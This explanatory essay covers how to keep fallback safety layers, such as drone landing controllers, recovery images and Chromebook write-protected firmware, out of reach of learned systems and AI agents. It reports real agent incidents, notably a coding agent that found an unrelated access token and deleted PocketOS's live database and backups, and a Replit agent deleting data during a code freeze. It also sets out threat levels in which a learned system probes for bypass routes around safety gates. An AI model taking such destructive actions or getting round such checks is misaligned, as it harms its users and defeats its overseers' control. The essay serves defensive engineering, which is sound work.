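# Keeping a fallback safety layer out of a learned system's reach

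## What a fallback safety layer is and who might change it

A fallback safety layer is the simple, conventionally programmed part of a machine that takes over, or stops the machine, when a more capable and less predictable part fails. Aircraft and industrial plants have had such layers for decades. They matter more now that neural networks handle some of the control. A neural network gets its behaviour from training instead of rules a programmer wrote, and engineers cannot check a large one line by line as they would ordinary control code.

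Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, describe a good example of this arrangement, a 1.2-kilogram quadcopter flown partly by a tiny neural network with two inner layers of 64 and 32 units. About 650 times a second, the network takes in 15 numbers describing the drone's position, attitude and motion, and puts out four, one for each motor. The researchers do not let the network handle takeoff or landing. Conventional controllers from PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, do both, and the network flies a square in between.

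Suppose a company builds a delivery drone this way and adds a second, larger onboard computer, on which an AI agent plans routes, adjusts settings and installs updates. The learned system is the network, the agent and every program the agent can run. The fallback layer is the PX4 landing controller and the hardware it needs. The trigger is whatever decides when the landing controller takes over, which could be a monitor, a timer, a failed check or a person with a switch. The company also keeps a recovery image, a known-good copy of the drone's software for restoring the machine after a bad update or an intrusion.

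None of this helps if the learned system can alter, erase or block the fallback layer. The network alone could hardly do so, since it outputs only four motor commands. The agent is the bigger worry because it can run programs and change files.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call the usual way of pairing two such controllers the Simplex architecture. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, describe its three parts. The advanced controller runs the machine in ordinary conditions and may contain neural networks; it is too complex for anyone to prove safe. The baseline controller is simple, and engineers have proved that it keeps the machine safe if it takes over in time. The switching logic hands control to the baseline controller when the machine is about to leave its recoverable states, those from which the baseline controller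 can still keep it safe. For example, a drone hovering at 50 metres is in a recoverable state, but it probably wouldn't be if it were upside down at 3 metres.

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the principle in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". It built on earlier work by Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, which sought control software that could change without becoming less dependable. The first use was for upgrades, where an operator wanted to try a new controller on a running plant and needed a fallback in case it failed. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis that Sha supervised, describes the principle more generally, as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

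*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses sorting a list as its main example. Suppose that engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct and have a fast one that they cannot verify. They run the two in separate compartments. The fast program may rearrange the items but may not add, delete or change any. When it finishes, a short check tests whether the list is in order. If the check fails, or a timer runs out first, the slow program sorts the list, so the answer is right whatever the fast program does.

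Motor commands are harder to check because nobody can tell whether a single command is correct by looking at it. Sha's solution is to judge the command's result. The switching logic rejects any command that might take the machine outside the region that the simple controller can handle, and lets the others through. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller written for that aircraft and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The aircraft should stay within the second controller's limits while the first is in control.

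The untrusted controller can even be a person. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe how a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system did this without diagnosing why the pilot had stopped flying. Hobbs and colleagues conclude more generally that the safety proof excludes the main controller, so the proof gets no harder as that controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when the controller changes.

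This is a large part of the pattern's appeal for machine learning, where developers often retrain and replace models. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, treat neural networks as untrustworthy by definition and design the rest of the system around that assumption. *E2E-Fly* (2026) describes a quadcopter that switches from learned flight to a stabilised hover when it detects a deviation or a hazard, or when the operator intervenes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) surveys variants of the pattern, including its extension from control to perception. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, extend it to large general-purpose models and describe the principle as separating capability from authority. However capable the learned controller is, it can move the machine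 only while the monitored safety conditions hold.

The guarantee depends on a verified baseline controller and correct switching. Maderbacher and colleagues complain that the original work and many recent papers simply assume both, though both are hard to get. Sha also requires, under the heading of protection, that faults in the complex part be unable to corrupt the simple part or the software that joins the two.

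Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, turn that condition into a formal assumption, which they call "no bypass". In their model a gate draws up, at each step, a set of approved actions. The machine carries out the learned system's proposal if it is in the set and engages the fallback if it is not, and the learned system has no other channel to the motors. They then prove that over T steps

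chance of a safety violation ≤ a₁ + a₂ + … + a_T + η

where each a is a bound on the chance that the approved set at that step contains an action it should not, and η is the remaining chance that the safety case made at design time fails. No term describes the learned system. The bound holds for a well-trained network, a broken one or a deliberately hostile one, and it holds if somebody swaps one for another in mid-flight. But the theorem takes "no bypass" as given. On a real drone it has to come from the way the memory, the start-up sequence and the wiring work.

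### Where the software sits

Hegre and colleagues' drone keeps everything on one flight controller, a small circuit board with 2 megabytes of flash memory and 1 megabyte of working memory. Flash memory and ROM (read-only memory) both keep their contents without power. Software can erase and rewrite flash memory, but it cannot change ROM after the manufacturer has set its contents. The drone's firmware is PX4. Firmware is the software stored in a device's own chips that runs its hardware directly.

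Write protection is a mechanism in the storage device or its wiring that blocks changes to a region of memory, regardless of which software attempts them. It gives part of a flash chip some of the permanence of ROM. With secure boot, each program in the start-up sequence checks the next before running it. It either checks for a valid signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, or compares the file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with the expected value. A reset stops whatever is running and restarts the processor from its fixed starting point, which begins the start-up sequence again. It doesn't erase flash memory, so any changes that software has saved there remain.

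The quadcopter stores the network and its fallback in the same flash memory. According to PX4's *Neural Networks*, a user who has trained a new network must rebuild the whole autopilot and install the result. The neural module takes up about 50 kilobytes, and many boards are nearly full, so PX4's developers suggest leaving out other modules, such as those for fixed-wing aircraft and rovers. They label the neural module experimental, and the arrangement is sensible for research flights. On the delivery drone, it would let any person or program able to install a new network install a new landing controller in the same operation.

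### What has to stay out of reach

Six things need protection: the fallback's code, its settings and thresholds, the recovery image, the trigger, the start-up path, and the wiring to sensors and actuators (the motors and other parts that move the machine). They depend on one another, so losing one can make the other five useless.

The code is the obvious part of the fallback layer that an agent might change. For example, a drone's agent that is short of flash memory for a larger network might install a build without the landing module. The trigger would still fire at the right moment, but the drone would have no landing code to switch to.

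Settings are easier to overlook. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* lists the conditions under which the autopilot will hold position, return, land or cut the motors, and nearly all of them are adjustable numbers. The action on losing the radio link can be set to "Disabled", and the action on crossing a geofence, a virtual boundary around the flight area, can be set to "None". Another protection sends the drone home when the battery has just enough charge left for the trip. If nobody has entered the battery's capacity and the battery does not report its own remaining time, this protection never triggers, and PX4 gives no warning. Only a cruder protection based on charge level remains. If an agent sets the low-battery action to "warn only", perhaps to finish one more delivery, low charge will no longer trigger a landing, even though the landing code is unchanged.

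Such changes survive a restart on ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot. Its *Complete Parameter List* explains that outside programs can set parameters by message and that ArduPilot keeps the values in persistent storage. Manufacturers can block at least some of these changes. Skydio's *Supported MAVLink Parameters*, a list for a commercial drone, marks the battery thresholds, the geofence action and the action on losing the link as read-only to programs that use MAVLink, a common message format for drones. Those programs can still change the level of obstacle avoidance, including to "Off", and set how long the drone waits, from 5 to 300 seconds, before it treats a link as lost.

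A trigger can fail to fire when it is needed, or fire when it should not. PX4's last-resort action, flight termination, turns off all the controllers, can release a parachute, and lasts until someone restarts the vehicle. PX4's *Flight Termination Configuration* warns that this is "not an independent Flight Termination System", so the parachute will not deploy if the autopilot crashes completely or loses power. The same page lists a companion computer, the kind of second onboard computer that runs the delivery drone's agent, as a possible source of the termination command. A learned system with access to that command could therefore bring down a healthy drone.

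Repeated attempts can also defeat a trigger that nobody has tampered with. Wan and colleagues consider a gate that tests proposed actions one at a time and wrongly passes 5% of the unsafe ones. If the learned system proposes another unsafe action after each rejection, and the errors are independent, the chance that one gets through in k tries is 1 − 0.95^k, or 40% after ten tries and 92% after fifty. This requires no hostile intent, because planning software normally retries. The paper's remedy is to make the gate's guarantee cover the whole set of approved actions at once, so that it holds however often or cleverly the learned system picks.

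The company uses the recovery image after the emergency, for example to restore landing code that it notices an intruder has altered. If the intruder's software can also write to the image, it could alter the image, and the company would then restore the altered version and believe the drone was clean. It could also erase the image, leaving the company nothing to restore from. Even an intact image may go unused if someone tampers with the start-up path, the sequence of programs that run between power-on and flight. In Hegre and colleagues' build, the neural module starts automatically when the board boots. A tampered start-up script could start that module and skip the landing controller, or never look for the recovery image, even if every other stored file was unchanged.

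Bad sensor data can make a sound procedure cause a crash, as happened with two Amazon delivery drones in December 2024. The first cut power to its six propellers at 217 feet and fell, and four minutes later the second did the same at 183 feet. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), citing documents from the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, reports that a software update had made the lidar, a laser distance sensor, easier for rain to confuse. Its false readings indicated that the drones had landed, so they shut off their propellers, as they should after a landing. An earlier model also had switches on its underside that closed on contact with the ground. Its software accepted a landing only when two of three sensors agreed, a source told Bloomberg, according to Futurism's *Droning On*. Nobody attacked these drones,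 but anyone able to feed false readings to a fallback layer could cause the same failure on purpose.

The outgoing connections matter as much. PX4's example network publishes its commands directly to the channel that the motors read, and whoever integrates it has to stop the ordinary controller from publishing there as well. Software alone determines which controller commands the motors. If the agent could keep sending motor commands after the switch, it would compete with the landing controller for the motors, even if the landing controller was working perfectly. Wan and colleagues assume that this bypass does not occur.

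### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

Security engineers classify this kind of damage by which of three properties is lost: integrity (nobody has changed the thing without authority), availability (it works when someone needs it), or confidentiality (only authorised people and programs can read it). A landing controller with one altered threshold has lost integrity, and an erased recovery image has lost availability.

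For a fallback layer, integrity and availability matter far more than confidentiality. PX4's landing code is public, but reading it doesn't let anyone change the copy on a particular drone. Some secrets must still stay confidential because they protect integrity and availability, especially the keys that sign updates and commands.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in how the PX4 autopilot accepts MAVLink messages. By default, PX4 doesn't require cryptographic proof of who sent a message, so anyone who can reach the link can send any message, including one that opens a command line on the autopilot. OSV's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. PX4 can reject unsigned messages, but only if the operator turns on message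 signing.

### Four levels of threat

Sha promises that the simple part will work "under a given fault model", meaning a stated list of things that can go wrong. For a fallback layer, that list has to include who or what might try to change the layer. Four levels cover most cases.

1. A mistake made with valid permissions. The agent has the right to change settings and changes the wrong one, or deletes a recovery image that it took for an old file. A tired technician can do the same.
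2. Hostile or hijacked software with full administrator rights but no physical access. It can do anything that software on that computer can do, including rewriting whatever memory the hardware leaves writable.
3. A learned system that itself searches for flaws. It looks for errors in the protections, such as a faulty signature check or a message that crashes the monitor, and uses what it finds.
4. People with physical, insider or supply-chain access. They can open the case and rewrite a chip, sign a bad update with a genuine key, or alter a part before the drone's maker receives it.

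Levels 1 and 2 assume nothing about a system's intentions. An agent can delete the wrong file when it is only trying to free some space. At level 2, the intentions may be entirely an outsider's, and the learned side of a machine is a likely way in. Nesti and colleagues point out that neural networks usually run on large software frameworks and a full operating system such as Linux, with many third-party libraries, and that the frameworks' programmers did not follow the practices of safety-critical work. Even an engineer who doubts that machines will scheme has good reason to isolate the landing controller from that software.

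The "no bypass" assumption is hardest to maintain at Level 3. Wan and colleagues' theorem covers a hostile learned system only if it sends its hostile proposals to the gate and waits for an answer. A system that searches for another route to the motors is trying to break the assumption, and if it succeeds, the bound no longer applies. The engineering is much the same whether someone told the system to search or its training rewarded getting round obstacles.

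A mechanism that stops one level may not stop the next. A read-only setting such as Skydio's stops an agent from changing the geofence action by mistake, but it doesn't stop level 2 software that can replace the firmware enforcing the rule. Write protection in the flash chip's wiring would stop that replacement, and a level 3 system would then have to find a flaw in the protected code or in the protection. A person at level 4 can remove the chip from the board. The levels are not strictly ordered by strength, because a thief with a screwdriver but no signing key may fail a signature check that a level 3 system has learned to bypass.

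## A coding agent that deleted a database and its backups

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent working for PocketOS, a small American software company, deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single command. Nobody had attacked the company or told the agent to delete anything. This is a clear example of threat level 1, a mistake made with valid permissions. The backups were PocketOS's equivalent of the delivery drone's recovery image.

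PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It rented its servers from Railway, a cloud provider, and used Cursor, a programming tool whose AI agent writes code and runs commands. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model.

### Nine seconds

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is the fullest account. Jer Crane, who founded PocketOS, posted it the day after the deletion, while the data was still missing. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the service where programmers test changes before customers see them. It found that some login credentials did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database on Railway.

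To do that, it needed an access token, a string of characters that a program sends in place of a password. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for everything else in the account, including deleting volumes. The agent sent Railway one request containing the token and the volume's ID. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the live customer data, without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, the whole process took nine seconds.

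When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Futurism fairly cautions that Crane's story relies heavily on this self-diagnosis, since a language model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with what produced the command. But the main facts don't depend on the agent's explanation, because Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that the deletion ran immediately.

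The backups disappeared with the volume because Railway stored them on it. Railway's documentation page *Backups* warned customers that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, and the warning was still there in December 2026. Backups stored this way help when a bad update scrambles some records, but not when someone deletes the volume, because the deletion destroys both the data and the copy.

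Crane's most recent surviving copy was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and on Saturday morning people arrived at rental counters to collect cars whose bookings were missing from the database. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

### What Railway recovered

On Sunday 26 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, as Leib reported in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026). Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed this and said the recovery took 30 minutes once the two made contact. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all of its data back. PocketOS therefore lost about two days of normal operation and the labour of the manual repairs, but not three months of records. Early reports that only the three-month-old copy had survived are now out of date, though they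 were accurate as far as Crane knew at the time.

It is less clear which copy Railway used. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the customer's backups "look unavailable" in Railway's dashboard, which suggests they still existed somewhere. He also says Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Either way, a copy survived the agent's request.

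PocketOS could not have planned on this. Eleven days earlier, another customer had sent Railway the same kind of deletion request for the wrong volume, apparently with no AI agent involved. That customer, antjanlaban (2026), asked in *Postgress volume lost* whether Railway had any snapshot of its own, and an employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The next day, Railway's support bot told mihaelgirotto01-ai (2026), in *Volume accidentally overwritten*, that Railway had no snapshots beyond those that customers configured. Crane waited more than 30 hours without learning whether recovery was possible.

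### Why the written rules did not stop the agent

PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, and Cursor adds its own. One rule that the agent quoted afterwards forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Read literally, that rule does not cover deleting a volume. A better-worded rule might have made the deletion less likely, but it would still have depended on the agent following it.

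Crane calls written instructions "advisory, not enforcing". The model receives them as part of its input text before it produces a command. Training makes it likely to follow them, but nothing afterwards compares the command with the instructions. The agent's request went straight to Railway, whose server had no record of PocketOS's rules and checked only the token, so there was no gate in Wan and colleagues' sense.

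An agent on Replit, another AI programming service, had also deleted a live database the year before. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the user, the investor Jason Lemkin, had told the agent in capital letters to make no more changes without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones, so that the protection no longer depended on the agent following instructions.

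The problem has persisted in newer models. In July 2026 the Russian site SecurityLab reported that Claude Opus 5, a successor to the model PocketOS used, had confused a live database with a test one. According to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, backups saved only part of the data.

People still recommend written rules, partly because the alternatives are missing. In the Railway forum thread *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, dimau asked for a token that would let an agent read data but not change it. The accepted answer said that Railway has no such token and that the user should instruct the agent to ask before doing anything destructive. That instruction is worth including because it takes little effort and will often work, but if the agent doesn't ask, Railway will still accept its request.

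Railway's own dashboard agent can only prepare a destructive change, which a person then has to approve. In May 2026 a customer reported in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026) that this agent had erased a database. The support bot pointed out that both changes in the customer's screenshots had the status "Discarded", so Railway had never carried them out. Railway's software enforces this approval step outside the model, but only for agents that go through the dashboard. A different agent with a broad token can still send requests directly, as the one at PocketOS did.

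### Was the customer at fault?

Many readers of Crane's post blamed Crane. The headline of Baba Aissa (2026), *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"), quotes one of them. The Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blames the decision to give an agent access to the live service. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* says PocketOS should have restricted the agent to a test environment.

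Crane says the agent was working in the test environment and got out on its own. That defence is weaker than it sounds, because an agent that can read a computer's files can in practice use every token stored in them, whatever its assigned task. PocketOS also had no recent copy outside Railway, although Railway's documentation warned about the backups. Crane was wrong to say that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Railway's *Public API* describes project tokens that work in only one environment, and a token limited to staging could not have affected the live volume.

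Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice clear and steered users towards too much access. If Crane needed to manage the live service's domains, a narrower token might not have helped much, because it would still have had to work in the live environment, and Railway did not offer one that could change domains but not delete volumes. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, goes further and calls such incidents failures of tools, not of agents. The argument suits Prisma, which published it on its blog and sells database tools. It is still reasonable here, because Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours before erasing them, while the same deletion sent by a program had no such delay.

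PocketOS and Railway could each have easily prevented the loss without relying on the agent to behave better. PocketOS could have stored a daily copy somewhere else, and Railway could have applied its existing delay to every deletion.

### Delayed deletion

Railway chose to delay deletion. A week after the incident, it announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that volumes deleted by a program's request would now also stay recoverable for 48 hours. Abdelwahab adds that Railway delays deleting the backups too. These delays would have been enough for PocketOS, since Crane was writing to Railway's managers within ten minutes.

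An agent cannot bypass the delay by sending another request, unless Railway has left a route that skips it, as it had before. Railway can remove the delay at any time. The more ordinary danger is that nobody notices the deletion within 48 hours, which could happen if an agent deletes a volume on a Friday afternoon and the staff don't return until Monday morning.

The delay also covers only one way of destroying data. A forum helper replying to *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) explained that a deleted volume has a grace period but a wiped one doesn't. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad had lost business records to a command run inside the database, which removed the tables but left the volume in place. They cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same help, but were told that Railway's safeguards apply to deleting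 the volume, and that Railway cannot reverse commands run inside a database unless the customer has set up backups. An agent that knows the database password can therefore still destroy data as the PocketOS agent did, using a different command.

### Separate accounts and credentials

A second copy, under an account that the agent's tokens cannot access, protects against all of these commands. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* says that if someone deletes the volume or the whole project, only exported copies kept elsewhere survive. It includes a script that exports the database every night at 03:00. With a nightly copy out of the agent's reach, PocketOS would have lost less than a day of data that Friday afternoon, even if Railway had recovered nothing.

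Whether the copy is separate depends on where it is stored and what the script's key can do. Railway's example puts the storage in the same project as the database, where an account-wide token may well reach it. The guide also suggests that the script delete old copies, so its key must have permission to do that. It would be safer to use a different provider and a key that can add files but not overwrite or delete them.

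The administrator of the second account can still erase everything in it, and so can an agent if the administrator's password or token is in a file it can read. This may not matter for a level 1 mistake, because an agent fixing a login problem has little reason to go through a second company's storage, but hostile software at level 2 would probably look for the backups first.

### Write-once storage and retention locks

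With write-once storage, even an administrator cannot change or delete a file until its retention period ends. The customer sets that period for each file, and the storage service enforces it. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes a related arrangement for one of its storage services, which keeps backups in a "vault" independent of the volume. The customer can set a minimum retention period for the vault, and Google Cloud applies it to the backups inside.

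The strength of such a lock depends on who can shorten the period. Amazon's S3 storage service offers two modes. In "governance" mode, an administrator with a special permission can lift the lock early. In "compliance" mode, nobody in the customer's account can, including its owner. Only compliance mode would still protect the backups if an agent or an intruder had found the owner's credentials.

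The lock is software on the provider's machines, so the provider's staff, or an intruder with their access, could in principle remove it. Closing the whole account can also delete the files. A Chromebook's protection is stronger in this respect because a chip enforces it, not an account. The lock is also temporary, so if an agent switches off the nightly export and nobody notices, the good copies expire one by one. A customer who uploads the wrong files cannot delete them and must pay to store them until the lock period ends.

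### Offline copies

Software cannot reach a disk or tape that is not connected to any computer, whatever tokens the software holds. Someone in the same room can still steal, damage or overwrite it. When somebody plugs it in to update it or restore from it, any program on that computer with enough rights can also erase it. Companies that restore data after an intrusion therefore need a clean computer as well as a clean copy.

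The usual weakness of an offline copy is that it's out of date, because a person has to remember to make it. If PocketOS had updated an offline disk every three months, it could have been little better off that Saturday than it was with its old backup.

Any of these copies can also fail. In October 2026 the Swedish version of the television contest *The Challenge* lost its finished season weeks before broadcast. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted the season, while the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor". The cause is still disputed, but TV4 says the backup system failed. The raw footage survived, so the producers can edit the season again. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly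 erased by an AI agent* reports that the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027.

Railway's guide recommends regularly practicing a restore to catch such failures early. The customer loads the latest copy into an empty database, compares its record count with the live database's, and writes down how long the restore took and how old the copy was. Those two figures show how long the customer would be offline after a real deletion and how much recent data it would lose.

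## Chromebooks: firmware that only physical access can rewrite

A Chromebook, a laptop that runs Google's ChromeOS, has a more physical lock than a cloud provider's retention lock. One flash chip holds both the program that starts the laptop and the program that repairs it. The chip's wiring prevents any software on the laptop from changing either program, and bypassing that protection requires physical access to the laptop.

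Google designed Chromebooks so that the flash chip should reject any change to the start-up firmware, even if the system is full of bugs and an attacker can write directly to every piece of hardware. The Chromium Projects' *Write protection*, a page from the open-source effort behind ChromeOS, classes this scenario as threat level 2. An AI agent with the same access would meet the same obstacle.

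### How the chip blocks a write

A processor uses a flash chip by sending it commands to read, erase or write at particular addresses. The chip also has registers that hold its settings, and some of these mark a range of addresses as read-only. *Safeguarding boot code and other critical data*, an article by the chip maker Winbond, explains that the chip ignores any erase or write command to a protected block. The standard settings protect between 1/64 and half of the chip. Newer ones can protect as little as 1/4096, which is 4 kilobytes of a 16-megabyte chip.

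The registers are not enough by themselves, because software can change them. A hostile program could clear the protection and then rewrite the firmware. The write-protect pin, one of the chip's metal contacts, prevents this. The laptop's circuit board holds the pin at a low voltage, which engineers call asserting it. While the pin is asserted and a separate register bit enables its protection, the chip rejects the command that changes the protection registers. Microchip's *5.2 Device Protection* documents a similar arrangement for another manufacturer's chip, so a drone maker could probably buy the same protection off the shelf.

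The pin alone does not protect the firmware either, because it only locks the registers that mark the firmware as read-only. The Chromium Projects' *Firmware / EC write protection* describes how this affects older Chromebooks, in which a screw holds the pin low. An owner can remove the screw, clear the registers and put the screw back. The pin is then asserted again, but the firmware stays writable because the registers no longer mark any of it as read-only. Anyone inspecting a second-hand laptop would have to read the registers as well as look for the screw.

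Even if a hostile program has every right that software can have on an intact Chromebook, its commands to erase the start-up firmware or clear the chip's protection registers have no effect. It can't raise the pin's voltage, which depends on the screw or, in newer laptops, on a separate chip. It can still erase the unprotected part of the flash chip and everything on the disk, and the laptop has to detect and repair that damage at its next start.

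The laptop's smaller processors have their own firmware, which follows a similar rule. The Chromium Projects explain that while the pin is asserted, software can switch this firmware's protection on but not off. In newer Chromebooks, a single signal protects the main flash chip, the embedded controller (a small processor that runs alongside the main one) and the fingerprint reader's processor. This is convenient, but turning off the signal exposes all three.

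### From power-on to a running system

At power-on, the main processor first runs the code in the write-protected region. This code is the root of trust because it checks other programs but is not itself checked. coreboot's *vboot*, a guide from an open-source firmware project, lists the conditions this trust depends on: the compiler added nothing when it translated the code, the processor follows its documented reset sequence, and the flash chip enforces its write-protect pin's setting and returns exactly the code written at the factory.

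Three checks follow, each made by the program that the previous check approved:

1. The read-only firmware checks the signature on the rewritable firmware.
2. The rewritable firmware checks the signature on the kernel, the core of the operating system.
3. The kernel checks the system disk, block by block, as programs read from it.

The Chromium Projects' *Firmware Verified Boot Crypto Specification* sets out how the signatures work. Google computes a hash H(F) of the firmware F and transforms it with a private key that only Google holds. The result is the signature S. The laptop applies the matching public key to S and accepts the firmware only if

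H(F) = RSA_public(S)

where RSA is the name of the signature method. Altered firmware has a different hash, so the old S no longer matches it. An attacker gains nothing by reading the public key, but one who could replace it with a key of their own could sign anything. It therefore has to sit in the write-protected region.

Google uses two levels of keys. The root key, in the read-only region, checks only a second key, which checks the firmware. If an intruder steals the second key, Google can issue another in an ordinary update. This arrangement also lets the root key stay in secure storage nearly all the time, which is important because no update can replace it.

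The disk needs a different method because it is much larger. According to The Chromium Projects' *Verified Boot*, checking the whole system disk before starting would have added at least five seconds on the small laptops of the time. The designers instead divided the disk into blocks of 4 kilobytes. A system of about 75 megabytes has roughly 19,200 blocks, each with its own hash. They grouped the hashes into bundles, hashed each bundle, and repeated the process until a single hash remained, which can be stored in the signed kernel. Changing a block changes its hash and every hash above it, so the kernel can detect the change when it reads that block.

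Only the beginning of this sequence is write-protected:

| Part of the system | Protection | What hostile software with full rights can do |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up code, root key and recovery firmware | Write protection | Read them, but not change them |
| Rewritable firmware, copies A and B | Signature check at each start | Alter or erase them; the next start detects it |
| Kernel, copies A and B | Signature check at each start | Alter or erase them; the next start detects it |
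| System disk | Hash check when a program reads a block | Alter or erase it; the kernel detects it after a restart |
| Recovery image on a USB stick | Signature check before use | Alter or erase it if the stick is plugged in |
| User's files and settings | Neither | Change them, and the changes survive a restart |

Signature checks run only when the laptop restarts, and they stop it from running damaged software but don't prevent the damage. Waking from sleep doesn't repeat the checks, so someone who only closes and reopens the lid may go on using a system that an intruder controls.

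The protection in the last row of the table is the weakest. The Verified Boot designers concede that they cannot protect data that a running system has to modify, such as network settings or the browser's start page. An intruder could set the start page to a site that attacks the laptop again after every restart, and all the signatures would still be valid. The delivery drone's battery threshold would be exposed in the same way if the drone's maker write-protected only the landing code.

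The Chromium Projects' *Firmware Boot and Recovery*, an early design document, notes that in some chips a modem processor runs first and then starts the main one. If the modem's firmware is writable, an intruder could control the laptop before its first check runs.

### When a check fails

Most failures aren't caused by attacks. An update may stop halfway, for instance, and leave a block of firmware erased but not yet rewritten. A Chromebook therefore has two copies of its rewritable firmware. The operating system installs an update over the copy it isn't using, and the laptop tries the new copy at the next start. If the new copy doesn't work, coreboot's software marks it as invalid and returns to the old one. The operating system confirms the new copy only after running on it for a while.

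If neither copy passes its check, the read-only code starts the recovery firmware, which is in the same write-protected region. The rewritable firmware tries both kernels. If both fail, it leaves a marker in memory that survives a restart, then restarts the laptop. The read-only code finds the marker and goes into recovery mode.

The recovery firmware turns on only enough hardware to read a USB stick or memory card, looks for a recovery image and checks the image's signature with a public key from the read-only region. If the signature is valid, it runs the image. Otherwise it displays instructions for making a recovery stick on another computer, and waits. The image contains a complete clean copy of the firmware and the system, replaces whatever is damaged, and wipes the user's local data. The designers preferred not to make the wipe optional, because most users would choose to keep their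 data and might keep the intruder's changes with it.

The design also calls for a way to start recovery by hand, ideally with a dedicated button. Pressing it during power-on sends the laptop to the recovery firmware, bypassing the rewritable firmware. Signatures can't replace this button, because a kernel built for the wrong type of processor could have a valid signature and still not run.

Plugging the stick into a compromised laptop before restarting it is risky, because the intruder's software can erase the image. An altered image would fail the signature check, so the user would lose only time. Some USB sticks have a switch that blocks writes in the stick itself. The similar-looking notch on an SD card only sends a signal to the computer's software, which can ignore it. For a recovery image stored inside the laptop, the designers suggest wiring its storage to get power only if someone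 holds the recovery button at start-up, so that software can't write to it during normal use.

Hostile software can still disable a Chromebook by corrupting both rewritable copies of its firmware. The laptop then won't start normally until someone plugs in a USB stick with a recovery image, which is annoying but safe. A drone flying at 50 metres can't be left inoperable until someone repairs it, so its landing controller would need to be in the protected region, ready to run without a recovery image.

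### Old software with a valid signature

A signature proves that Google made a piece of software, but not that the software is still safe to run. Suppose version 4 of the firmware has a serious flaw that Google fixes in version 5. Version 4 still has a valid signature, so an intruder with full rights could carry out a rollback attack by writing it back to the flash chip, restarting the laptop and exploiting the old flaw.

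Chromebooks prevent it by storing the lowest acceptable version numbers outside the flash chip, in a TPM (trusted platform module), a small security chip. Every signing key has a number K and every firmware release has a number F. The read-only firmware rejects a release if

K < stored K, or K = stored K and F < stored F

The key number blocks firmware signed with an old key that someone may have stolen, and the firmware number blocks old releases signed with the current key. Google can therefore retire a flawed release without taking the root key out of storage to issue a new key.

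The stored number can't rise as soon as an update arrives, because a failed update would then leave the laptop with no acceptable firmware. Under the specification, the stored number instead matches the lower of the two copies' version numbers. For example, if copy A is at version 4 and copy B has just received version 5, the stored number remains 4 and the laptop can still return to copy A. Once version 5 has started successfully and replaced copy A as well, the stored number becomes 5 and version 4 will no longer run.

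These counters also have to be out of the intruder's reach. The Chromium Projects' *TPM Usage* explains that on a normal start the read-only firmware raises the firmware counter if necessary, never lowers it, and locks it before anything else runs. The rewritable firmware does the same for a separate kernel counter. The kernel counter also protects the system disk if the kernel contains the disk's final hash, because an old disk would then pass the hash check only with an old kernel.

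In recovery mode, both counters stay unlocked and Google's boot code skips its check for old kernel keys. The designers allow this deliberately because an owner may have a good reason to install an older system. They object only to installing one without the owner's knowledge. The counters therefore defend against remote intruders, but a visitor with a few minutes and an old, validly signed recovery stick may be able to install flawed software.

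### From a screw to a security chip

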